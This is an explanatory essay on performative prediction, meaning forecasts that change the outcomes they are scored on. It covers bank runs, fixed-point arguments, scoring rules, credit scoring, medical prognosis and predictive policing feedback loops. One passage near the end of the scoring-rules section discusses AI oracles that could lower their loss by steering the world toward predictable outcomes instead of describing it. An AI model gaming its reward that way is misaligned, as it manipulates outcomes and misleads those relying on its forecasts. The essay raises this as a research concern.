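# Performative prediction: when forecasts change the outcomes they are scored on

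## How a forecast can change the outcome it is scored on

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a lender's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the lender may raise the interest rate to cover that risk, and the higher payments make default more likely. Economists and sociologists argued about cases like this for most of the twentieth century, usually cases involving prices, elections or banks. Machine learning researchers took up the subject around 2020.

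The standard example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a fictional Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some depositors believe the rumour and queue to withdraw their money, and the queue persuades others to join. Because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the withdrawals ruin it within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that causes behaviour which makes the account true. He noted that such prophecies are hard to dislodge because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. Astronomers do not have this problem, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect when it returns.

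Merton's requirement that the prophecy start out false is hard to apply, because it is often unclear what was true before anybody acted. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the case of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back, leaving it unclear whether the crowd was violent to begin with. Biggs instead asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and the definitions used from here on take the same approach. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely by being made or acted on, while a self-defeating forecast makes it less likely. If the rumour about the Last National Bank had prompted a central bank to lend it plenty of cash, the same forecast of ruin might have been self-defeating. Neither term implies that the forecast turns out exactly right or wrong. For example, a forecast of 30% that raises the true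 chance from 10% to 20% is self-fulfilling but still too high.

### Three ways to look right

A streak of true predictions is usually a good reason to trust a predictor, but *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that it should not always be, because a prediction may have made itself true. A forecast can look better than it was in three different ways, and you can't tell from a table of forecasts and results which one occurred.

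The forecast may change the event. The bank really closes. In a hospital, a model gives a patient poor odds, the doctors hold back an aggressive treatment, and the patient dies. van Amsterdam et al. (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a medical model can stay accurate after deployment while it makes patients worse off. (The effect can also run the other way. *Prediction, performativity and potential outcomes* has the example of a pneumonia patient whose low risk score misleads the people doing triage, so that the score defeats itself.)

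A forecast may also change only what people record about the event. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to do very well. The teacher might therefore set harder work, so that the pupil learns more, or might mark the same essays more kindly, which raises the pupil's grades without any change in learning. Biggs counts the harder work as a self-fulfilling prophecy and the kinder marking as mere confirmation bias. The distinction is sensible, but anyone who scores the teacher's forecast against the gradebook will see the same success in both cases.

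Finally, the forecast may change which outcomes are observed. A lender that rejects an applicant it expects to default never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. It can therefore count the approved borrowers who defaulted, but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

Real cases can combine these effects. Researchers normally check a prognosis against what later happened to the patient. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) points out that this check fails once doctors act on a prognosis and so bring it about, because the death is real but the data don't show whether treatment would have saved the patient and proved the prognosis wrong. Sorting out such a case takes more than one kind of evidence. Researchers can detect a changed event by comparing outcomes with and without the forecast. To detect a changed record, they need a measurement that the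 forecast's users do not control, and to detect a changed sample, they need outcomes from people the model would have turned away.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument, a forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome it predicted, which makes the forecast invalid. *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* gives an example that fits this pattern. If people are told in May that the boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, which ends the boom early.

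The last step is the weak one. A forecast can move the outcome closer to what it predicted, as the bank run shows. Even when it moves the outcome further away, the forecaster might have anticipated this and announced a different number.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, expressed this second thought mathematically. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect because nobody else hears them. In their model of a market price, as Palacio-Vera (2023) describes it in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the price depends on what suppliers expect, which in turn depends on the published forecast. Simon studied elections, in which a poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).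 Both models contain a response function, R, which gives the outcome R(x) that follows from announcing a forecast x. A forecast that is still correct after it is announced is a fixed point of R, where R(x) = x.

In a hypothetical election with an underdog effect, a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no poll were published. If a poll is published, the candidate gets 75% minus half the share the poll predicts. Publishing 60%, which would have been correct had it stayed private, therefore lowers the result to 45%, and the pollster is wrong by 15 points. The pollster would be right by publishing 50%, since the result would then be 50%.

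Does such a number always exist? Simon's argument needs a pencil and a square.

1. Let both sides of the square run from 0 to 1, with the announced forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side.
2. Rule the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. On this line the outcome equals the forecast.
3. Mark R(0), the outcome of announcing 0, on the left edge. It cannot lie below the diagonal, which starts at the bottom corner.
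4. Mark R(1) on the right edge. It cannot lie above the diagonal, which ends at the top corner.
5. Now draw R from the left mark to the right one, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil. The line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so somewhere it must touch.

In symbols, R(x) − x is at least zero at one end of the range and at most zero at the other, so if it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in the range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several quantities at once.

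The graph of R can be drawn without lifting the pencil if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in the outcome. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, collects reasons to doubt that real response functions are like this. Ten voters can give a candidate only eleven different shares, newspapers round their polls, and shoppers treat a price of 40 dollars as a good deal more than 39.99. Suppose that in a town of ten voters any forecast up to 50% brings the candidate six votes, and any higher forecast only four. The graph then jumps over the diagonal, and no announcement is correct. A jump removes the guarantee of a correct forecast, but the graph may well meet the diagonal somewhere else, and Harel says only that a correct forecast "might be" impossible in such cases.

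People who want the forecast to fail are harder to deal with. Grunberg and Modigliani compared the forecaster to a player in a game of matching coins who has to show their coin first, but they thought the case unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, and imagines wheat growers under a price cap who grow less than the ministry's economist predicted, to discredit the economist and get the cap raised. This seems possible but, as Harel concedes, it is hard to establish because anyone who did it would hide it.

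*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a newer result that allows for jumps in R, but the forecaster has to randomise. In the ten-voter town, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 50% and 51%. The results would be 60% and 40%, which average 50%, so a test too coarse to tell 50% from 51% would not find the forecasts biased. The general method runs an algorithm that forecasts over many rounds and corrects for its past errors, whatever the response has been. The final predictor then picks at random among the rules the algorithm used in those rounds. Its remaining bias shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, however jagged R is.

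So Morgenstern was wrong about what is possible in principle, but a forecaster still has to find the fixed point before announcing it, and may never do so. Palacio-Vera notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, finding it requires knowing the whole of R, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

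If people always sell a little ahead of whatever date they hear, the only forecast about the boom that can come true is that it ends today. The bank is a harder case because it has three fixed points. Let x be the announced probability that the bank fails, and suppose the actual probability is R(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Low forecasts reassure depositors (announce 30% and the risk is about 22%), while high ones start a run (announce 70% and it is about 78%). R(x) equals x at 0, 50% and 100%, so all three forecasts are correct once announced. Announcing 0 saves the bank and announcing 100% destroys it, but the theorem provides no basis for choosing between them.

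### What a score rewards

A forecaster who earns something by being right may have a preference, though, and seeing why takes a little vocabulary.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was, so lower is better. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and expected loss is the average loss under that distribution. Machine learning has traditionally assumed that the distribution does not change while the model learns it. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as forecast. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Good calibration alone shows little skill, because a forecaster who announces the yearly average every day also has it.

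A proper scoring rule is a rule for scoring probability forecasts under which honest reports score best, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The usual example is squared error. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not; a forecast p then has the loss (y − p)². If the true probability is q, the expected loss works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero when p = q, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. The second part measures how uncertain the event is.

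But if the forecast moves q, R(p) replaces q and both parts of the expected loss depend on the announcement. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% is honest and has an expected loss of 0.25. A forecast of 60% is wrong, since the risk it causes is nearly 65%, yet its expected loss is only about 0.23 because the outcome has become easier to predict. Forecasts of 0 and 100% both have an expected loss of zero, so the scoring rule ranks them equally, even though the bank survives after the first and fails after the second.

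The honest 50% is in fact the worst-scoring announcement on the whole curve. Perdomo proves that this can happen on a large scale: a predictor can pass every calibration test and still have the highest loss available, explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accordingly separate two ways of getting a low loss. Learning means describing current conditions better, and steering means lowering loss by changing the outcomes instead. (A model can also sit at a fixed point of its own, where retraining on the data it causes returns the same model; they call this performative stability.)

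All of this can happen even if the forecaster has no stake in the bank, which is why it interests people who work on oracles, AI systems built only to answer questions or make predictions, not to act. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes an oracle that maximises a proper scoring rule while its predictions influence the world. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that such an oracle gains both from becoming more accurate and from making the outcome more predictable, but the rule accounts only for the first. Whether ordinary training would teach a system to exploit the second is disputed. Still, anyone who builds, buys or audits a predictor that is rewarded for being right, whether it scores borrowers or banks, has to work out when it could earn more reward by changing the world than by describing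 it.

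## Testing whether a prediction causes its outcome: lending and medicine

Suppose a lender scores a group of similar borrowers, and each borrower's probability of default is 0.08 + 0.5 × s, where s is the announced score. If the lender charged everybody its basic interest rate without scoring them, 8% would default. When it uses scores, it charges more to borrowers with higher predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a percentage point of actual risk.

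The forecast is correct when s = 0.08 + 0.5s, which gives s = 0.16. The lender announces 16%, and 160 of every 1,000 borrowers default. The score is perfectly calibrated, even though it caused 80 of those defaults. An auditor who compares forecasts with results will find nothing wrong, no matter how many years of data the lender provides. If the lender had announced 8%, the borrowers' true risk before anyone scored them, 12% would have defaulted. The auditor would have judged that score too low, even though it would have caused 40 defaults per 1,000 borrowers instead of 80.

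Good accuracy after deployment shows only that forecasts and outcomes agree. To learn whether the score is harmless, the auditor needs the 8%, the default rate the same borrowers would have had without the score. The lender's records can't contain that figure if every borrower in them was scored. Four kinds of test can supply all or part of it.

### Four tests

The most direct test is to withhold the score from a random group of borrowers. The lender charges them the basic rate, or does whatever it did before it had the model, and then compares the two groups' default rates. In the example, 16% of the scored group and 8% of the unscored group default. Because chance alone decided who was in each group, the score accounts for the difference. This test measures the score's total effect, including effects that arise in ways nobody thought of, but it doesn't identify how they arise.

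The test also compares the score with only one alternative, loan officers working without a model. If those officers would have made the same pessimistic predictions and charged the same rates, the test finds no difference, even though the predictions may be causing many defaults. If the score decides who gets a loan as well as what they pay, the two groups of borrowers differ from the start, so the lender has to limit the comparison to applicants it would have approved either way.

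The groups may need to be large, because a small trial may miss an effect that matters. The lender needs about 250 borrowers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 20,000 in each group to detect a fall from 16% to 15%.

Another design randomises the decision that follows from the score rather than the score itself, so borrowers with the same score pay different interest rates. This measures the effect of the interest rate on default. If ten more points of score raise the interest rate by four points, and each of those four points raises the default rate by 1.25 points, then ten more points of score raise the default rate by five points, which is the slope of 0.5 in the example. The design misses any effect that doesn't go through the interest rate, such as a borrower giving up after hearing about a bad score. It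 often can't be used in medicine, because doctors can't randomly choose whose ventilator to switch off.

If nobody will randomise, a cut-off can sometimes be used instead. Suppose the lender charges a higher rate for scores of 15% and above. Borrowers at 14.9% and 15.1% are almost equally risky but pay different rates, so a jump in defaults between them is probably due to the rate. The comparison fails if something else changes at the same score, or if loan officers move favoured applicants below the cut-off. Even when it works, it measures the effect only for people near the cut-off. If the interest rate in the worked example rises smoothly with the score, defaults don't jump anywhere, and the test will find no effect even though the score causes half the defaults.

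Finally, the lender can run the model silently before using it, computing the scores but showing them to nobody, and then wait for the outcomes. In the example, 8% of borrowers default during the silent run, so a score of 16% is twice the observed rate. This is a useful warning, because the model would look perfect in use. But a silent run can't measure the effect of deployment, because it takes place beforehand. The lender could compare defaults in the silent and live months, but a recession in between would also raise them.

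### Interest rates and default

In the usual account of lending, which Fybish and Susnjak (2025) follow in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a high score leads to default through the burden of a higher interest rate. The step from score to rate is easy to check, because the lender's price list sets it out. The step from rate to default is harder. Lenders charge high rates to people they expect to default, so high rates and defaults would go together even if the rates did nothing. (Simulations of lending, such as the one by Perdomo and colleagues, assume a response instead of measuring it.)

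In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) measured this step by randomising the decision. In 2003 a large South African lender, which typically charged about 200% a year, wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a random interest rate, no higher than their usual one. Loan officers assessed the people who applied without knowing the experimental rates. After that, a computer revealed the contract rate, which was lower than the rate in the letter in 41% of cases. Borrowers who had accepted the same offer therefore paid different rates by chance. Once the paperwork was complete, the lender also told 47% of clients that they would keep their low rate on further loans for a year, provided they stayed in good standing. In all, 4,348 people borrowed.

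The rate people actually paid had little measurable effect. One extra percentage point a month raised the share of months in arrears, which averaged 22%, by 0.6 points, and this increase was only marginally significant. It raised the share of accounts in collection, which averaged 12%, by 0.1 points, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

The lender normally charged between 7.75% and 11.75% a month on a four-month loan, depending on the client's risk category. If its safest and riskiest categories were ten points apart in predicted default, a slope of 0.5 would require each monthly point of interest to add 1.25 points of default, as in the worked example. For accounts in collection, the experiment's margin of error extends to about 1.1 points. An effect as strong as the one in the example therefore looks unlikely among these borrowers, but the experiment can't rule out a weaker one.

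The added burden may have been too small to matter. The median loan was 1,000 rand, about a third of the median borrower's gross monthly income. Going from the lowest normal rate to the highest adds 27 to 40 rand, or roughly 1% of that income, to each of four monthly payments, depending on how the lender calculates interest. A few extra percentage points on a mortgage would take a much larger share of income, so the result may not apply to large, long loans. It also doesn't cover people charged more than the usual rate because of a bad score, since the experiment only lowered rates, and only for returning clients with good records.

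The promise about future loans had a much larger effect, cutting default by 13% to 21% of the average, depending on the measure. Bigger discounts had bigger effects. Karlan and Zinman attribute this to moral hazard: borrowers try harder to repay when they have more to lose. The experiment didn't vary anybody's credit score, but it suggests another way for a score to cause default. Borrowers who expect expensive credit whether or not they repay have less reason to protect a good record than borrowers who could lose a low rate. An auditor who randomised only the current interest rate would not detect this effect.

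### Credit ratings and borrowing costs

A credit rating can similarly affect whether a company defaults. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a firm that has to pay more interest when its rating falls. The shareholders default once cash flow drops below the level at which the firm is worth keeping in business. A lower rating raises that level by making the debt more expensive, so the shareholders default sooner and the firm becomes a worse risk, as the rating implied.

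An agency that cares only about accuracy may therefore have several correct rating policies to choose from, much as more than one forecast could have been correct for the Last National Bank. One of Manso's numerical examples has three such policies. The expected cost of bankruptcy is close to zero under the most lenient and about 10% of the value of the firm's assets under the harshest, although the ratings are equally accurate under both.

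These figures come from a model and depend on how it assumes the firm's cash flow behaves. Manso finds three solutions in an example where cash flow tends to return to a long-run average, but only one where it follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which percentage changes are random and independent. If the interest payments don't depend on the rating, there is no feedback loop.

The evidence is better for the step from rating to borrowing cost. In April 1982 the rating agency Moody's split its grades more finely, so that a firm rated A became A1, A2 or A3 without any change in its business. A study by Kliger and Sarig, which Manso cites, found that bond yields moved in the direction the new labels implied. This comes close to the test of withholding a score, since Moody's had not published the finer grades before. But the study measured what firms paid to borrow, not how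 many more of them defaulted as a result.

Rating agencies have struggled with the circularity. The energy company Enron had debts with rating triggers, contract terms that take effect when a rating falls. Days after Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard and Poor's explained why such triggers typically didn't affect its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." Manso replies that ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate, because two otherwise identical firms will default at different times if only one has triggers.

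Manso proposes that each firm pay its agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives. An agency that still put accuracy first would use the fee only to break ties between equally accurate policies, and would choose the lenient one. Critics of the rating industry worry that fees from rated firms lead to flattering ratings. Manso agrees that the concern is valid, so the argument works only if the fee is small compared with the agency's interest in its reputation.

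### A model that stays accurate while patients do worse

Medical researchers often judge a prognostic model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

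van Amsterdam et al. call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. They call it harmful to a group of patients if that group does worse than it did under the old treatment policy. Their "self-fulfilling" is not quite the sense used so far, since it concerns ranking, and even a model with no effect on anybody meets the definition. The two properties can occur together, and then the usual monitoring reports a success.

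In one example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who don't stand to gain from it instead of those who do.

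In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours. When the centre treats everyone, 60% of these patients and 40% of the others survive six months, and the AUC is 0.60. If the fast-growing group stops receiving radiotherapy, its survival drops to 25%, while nothing changes for the slow-growing group. Overall survival falls from 50% to 42.5%, but the AUC rises to 0.68 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. In simulations, van Amsterdam et al. found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

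A calibration check would have revealed this, at least at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% survived. Van Amsterdam et al. prove a more general result. Suppose a model is well calibrated on historical data, and doctors then use it to decide whom to treat. It can stay well calibrated only if, for each kind of patient it distinguishes, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment makes no difference on average. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is therefore useless for deciding on treatment, because using it changed no group's average outcome.

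Despite this result, calibration is not a sufficient safety check. If the centre refits its model on the new data, the model will predict 25% for fast-growing tumours and be right, just as the lender's 16% was right. A fall in calibration after deployment is a reason to check whether the predictions are changing outcomes, though it could also have an unrelated cause, such as a change in which patients arrive.

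The model predicted survival, but the centre needed to know how much each patient would benefit from treatment. Van Amsterdam et al. recommend building models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, so that doctors can treat the people for whom the difference is large. Building such models requires either large randomised trials or observational data that record everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes, and hospitals often have neither.

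### Withdrawing life support after a poor prognosis

Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest stay in a coma, and many of those die after doctors and relatives agree to stop life support because the prognosis is poor. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe Hans, a 62-year-old man whose tests suggest severe brain damage. His physician and family decide to withdraw treatment, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The prognosis changed the outcome if Hans would otherwise have recovered, and only the way he died if he would have died anyway, but the hospital's records look the same in both cases.

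*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2022) reviews how machine learning trained on such records can make the problem worse. A model may learn that patients with certain signs die, without any information about which of them died after life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn. The model's predictions and doctors' pessimism may then reinforce each other. A model's mistakes can also start a new self-fulfilling prophecy, and a choice that was once correct can become one as medicine improves.

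An example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* fits the last of these. A hospital uses a model to identify patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including people who have had stem-cell transplants, and denies them ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO then improves enough to help the transplant patients, but because they never receive it, the improvement never appears in the data.

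*Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a model on 1,254 comatose patients, 29% of whom woke up. One model counted every patient who hadn't woken after life support was withdrawn as a failure to wake. The other treated whether those patients would have woken as unknown. The first model was systematically more pessimistic about the patients most likely to have life support withdrawn.

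This gap is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy but doesn't measure one. The second model in effect assumes that patients taken off life support would have done as well as similar patients who stayed on it. If doctors withdrew support from people who were worse off in ways the data didn't record, the model overestimates how well those people would have done. As a related remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and accepts that this leaves the model less to learn from.

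In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) used the judgement of 38 experts to estimate how many of these patients might have recovered. From 2,391 comatose patients at a single centre, they selected the 1,431 who had died either after life support was withdrawn, or of organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have held back some treatment. Three or four experts reviewed each case and separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

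In 64% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. One percent is a low threshold, and the figure depends on the most optimistic member of each panel. All the experts agreed on at least 1% in only 16% of cases, and at least one gave 10% or more in 14%. The median estimate was below 1%. The experts also knew that these patients had died, and they had trained in a system where mistakes stay hidden. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without disclosing the outcome, the experts typically rated recovery more likely than not. That is reassuring about clear cases, but no one can check the estimates for the patients who died.

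A better check comes from patients whose doctors continued life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 68 of them had died or were seriously disabled. Nobody with two or more bad test results in the first fortnight had a good outcome. This suggests that, when doctors wait and combine several tests, a poor prognosis mostly reflects the patient's condition rather than causing the outcome.

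Single early tests did worse. Among 29 patients whose reflexes were checked in the first week and who later had a good outcome, five had lost both their pupil and corneal reflexes when they were checked. If a hospital had stopped treatment based on this sign alone, some patients who could have recovered would have died, and each death would have seemed to confirm the prediction.

The German study also has weaknesses. It had only 33 good outcomes, so finding no mistaken prognoses among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. The doctors knew the test results, and could still have treated some patients less intensively or withdrawn support after the four weeks. But other evidence supports its result. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed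 on life support despite poor findings. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* notes that evidence can also come from places where law, religion or culture rules out withdrawal, though doctors there may still make less effort for patients they expect to die.

The expert review and the German study may not conflict. The German patients had all been in a coma for three days, and their tests were spread over two weeks. At the centre in the expert review, a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, although guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. However, the experts were more pessimistic about the patients who died early. Self-fulfilling prognoses probably cause some deaths after cardiac arrest, but nobody has a reliable count.

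### When a forecast ought to change the outcome

A medical forecast that prompts useful treatment is supposed to change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The hospital arranges follow-up care for those at high risk, and fewer of them return than the model predicted. Monitoring the model's accuracy can then do harm, because the AUC may fall as a result of the successful care, and the hospital may scrap a model that was helping.

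A prediction's effect on the outcome is therefore not in itself a reason to object to using it. A change in accuracy doesn't show whether the effect is good unless we also know who received treatment before the prediction was used. Van Amsterdam et al. work out what each combination of accuracy change and earlier treatment policy implies in a simple case with two kinds of patient, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same.

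| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the top row. Care for patients with slow-growing tumours didn't change, so a higher AUC must mean the other patients are doing worse. In the bottom row, treatment goes to high-risk patients who used to receive none. If the AUC falls, their risk has moved closer to everyone else's, and the treatment is working. The table is meant for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, when nobody tested it properly beforehand. van Amsterdam et al. don't recommend relying on it for new models.

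For those they recommend a cluster randomised trial, a version of the withholding test in which some caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Randomising caregivers instead of patients makes sense because a doctor who has learned from the model's forecasts on one patient can't forget them when treating the next. The trial compares how the two sets of patients fare, regardless of how accurate the forecasts were. If patients do better under the doctors who have the model, it is helping, even if its AUC has fallen sharply. The hospital should also choose in advance which groups of patients to examine separately, because the average outcome can be good even when one group has lost a treatment it needed.

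The trial still needs a definition of a better outcome. Survival is the obvious choice for most treatments, but Elmer, Coppler and colleagues point out that relatives can properly choose to withdraw life support even when recovery is possible, for instance because the patient might not have accepted the likely quality of life. A prognosis that leads to more deaths has therefore not necessarily harmed anyone, provided the family had a fair estimate of the chances when they decided. In lending, lenders and borrowers want different things. A higher rate that pushes some borrowers into default may still be profitable if the others pay enough extra, so a lender that tests its score only against profit could record harm to borrowers as a success.

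## Testing for feedback in predictive policing

Police forces know how many crimes are recorded in their city but not how many are committed, whereas lenders know which borrowers defaulted and hospitals know which patients died. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which the public brings to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol.

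Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it, and police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol or whom to visit. Suppose two streets have the same amount of drug dealing, and the software picks one. Officers go there and find drugs, while nobody checks the other street. The new records seem to confirm the forecast, but it changed only how much dealing the police saw, not how much took place. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, conclude that a model trained on such records is "predicting future policing, not future crime."

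### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues show how this can get worse over time. In their simplest model, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district.

1. Each morning, somebody draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The officer spends the day in the district of that colour, so a district with 60% of the recorded crime gets the officer on about 60% of days.
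2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, a ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.
4. The district without the officer adds nothing to the records, whatever happened there.

Suppose both districts have a true rate of 10%, but the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B because police used to patrol A more. On Monday the officer goes to A and finds a crime, so the count becomes seven to four and A's chance of the next visit rises from 60% to 64%. On Tuesday the officer goes to A again and finds nothing. On Wednesday the officer finds a crime in B, and A's chance falls to 58%.

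These small swings continue, but nothing moves A's share of the urn towards the true figure of 50%. At the starting proportions, over 100 days police make about 60 visits to A and find six crimes, and make about 40 visits to B and find four. The urn then holds twelve balls for A and eight for B, so A's share is still 60%. An auditor would find that 60% of the newly recorded crimes were in A, exactly as forecast.

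In the long run, A's share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution's shape here depends only on the starting counts, not on the true crime rates. With six balls and four, A's final share averages 60%, and B has about a one in four chance of ending up with more than half the patrols. If the officer tossed a coin each morning instead, A's share of the records would converge on 50%.

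Suppose instead that the rates differ, with A's at 10% and B's at 11%, so that B has 52.4% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. Whatever the current split, B's share of new records is slightly larger than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing.

The table shows this for a simplified version in which the police make 1,000 patrols per round and divide them according to the crimes found in the previous round.

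| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |

The theorem gives the long-run split of patrols but not how long it takes to get there. In this example B doesn't get 90% of the patrols until round 25, which could be decades away if each round is a year. An urn that never discards old records is slower still. If it starts with 50 balls of each colour, and we ignore chance, it has to grow to about 7,200 balls before B's share reaches 60%. Patrols shift much faster when the difference in crime is larger. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would get 94% of the patrols in the fifth round of the simplified version.

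Reports from the public also hold the process back, because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports can't remove the error completely. But if reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, and the public reports crime at the true rate, their formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offences that police find for themselves, such as drug possession. (Reports bring a different bias if people in one district trust the police less and call them less often.)

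### Correcting for where police looked

Ensign and colleagues propose drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and recording the crime only if that ball has the other district's colour. The more often police visit a district, the more of its discovered incidents this correction discards.

Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 900 of every 1,000 patrols and B gets 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which leaves 9 from each. If B's rate were 11%, the correction would leave 9 from A and 9.9 from B, which matches the true ratio of 10:11.

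A force could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to the chance that a patrol was sent to the area, as survey statisticians do when they sample some groups more heavily than others. Either way, the force only adjusts the data going into the software, so it doesn't need access to the program itself. Incidents reported by the public don't need this adjustment, since they don't depend on where officers were sent.

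The correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate in both districts. If they search more people per visit in A, the bias stays. The correction also assumes that the officers' presence doesn't prevent any crime, and it can't estimate the crime rate in a district that police never visit.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac tested the feedback argument on data from Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

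They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents with extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, though estimated rates of drug use were similar. This part of the study shows that a model can reproduce a bias in its data, but it doesn't involve feedback, because the hypothetical patrols had no effect on the records.

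To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to its data. The algorithm's forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked. Because the 20% increase was assumed, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols increased recorded crime, but not whether they do or by how much.

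Critics questioned whether a survey based on where drug users live can show where drug crimes happen. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a reply from the research group behind the simulation, points out that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, because even representative data would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts. That is correct, given the assumption about patrols. A separate limitation is that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force, as The Markup (2021) noted. Vendors haven't released their raw data, so independent reviews are rare.

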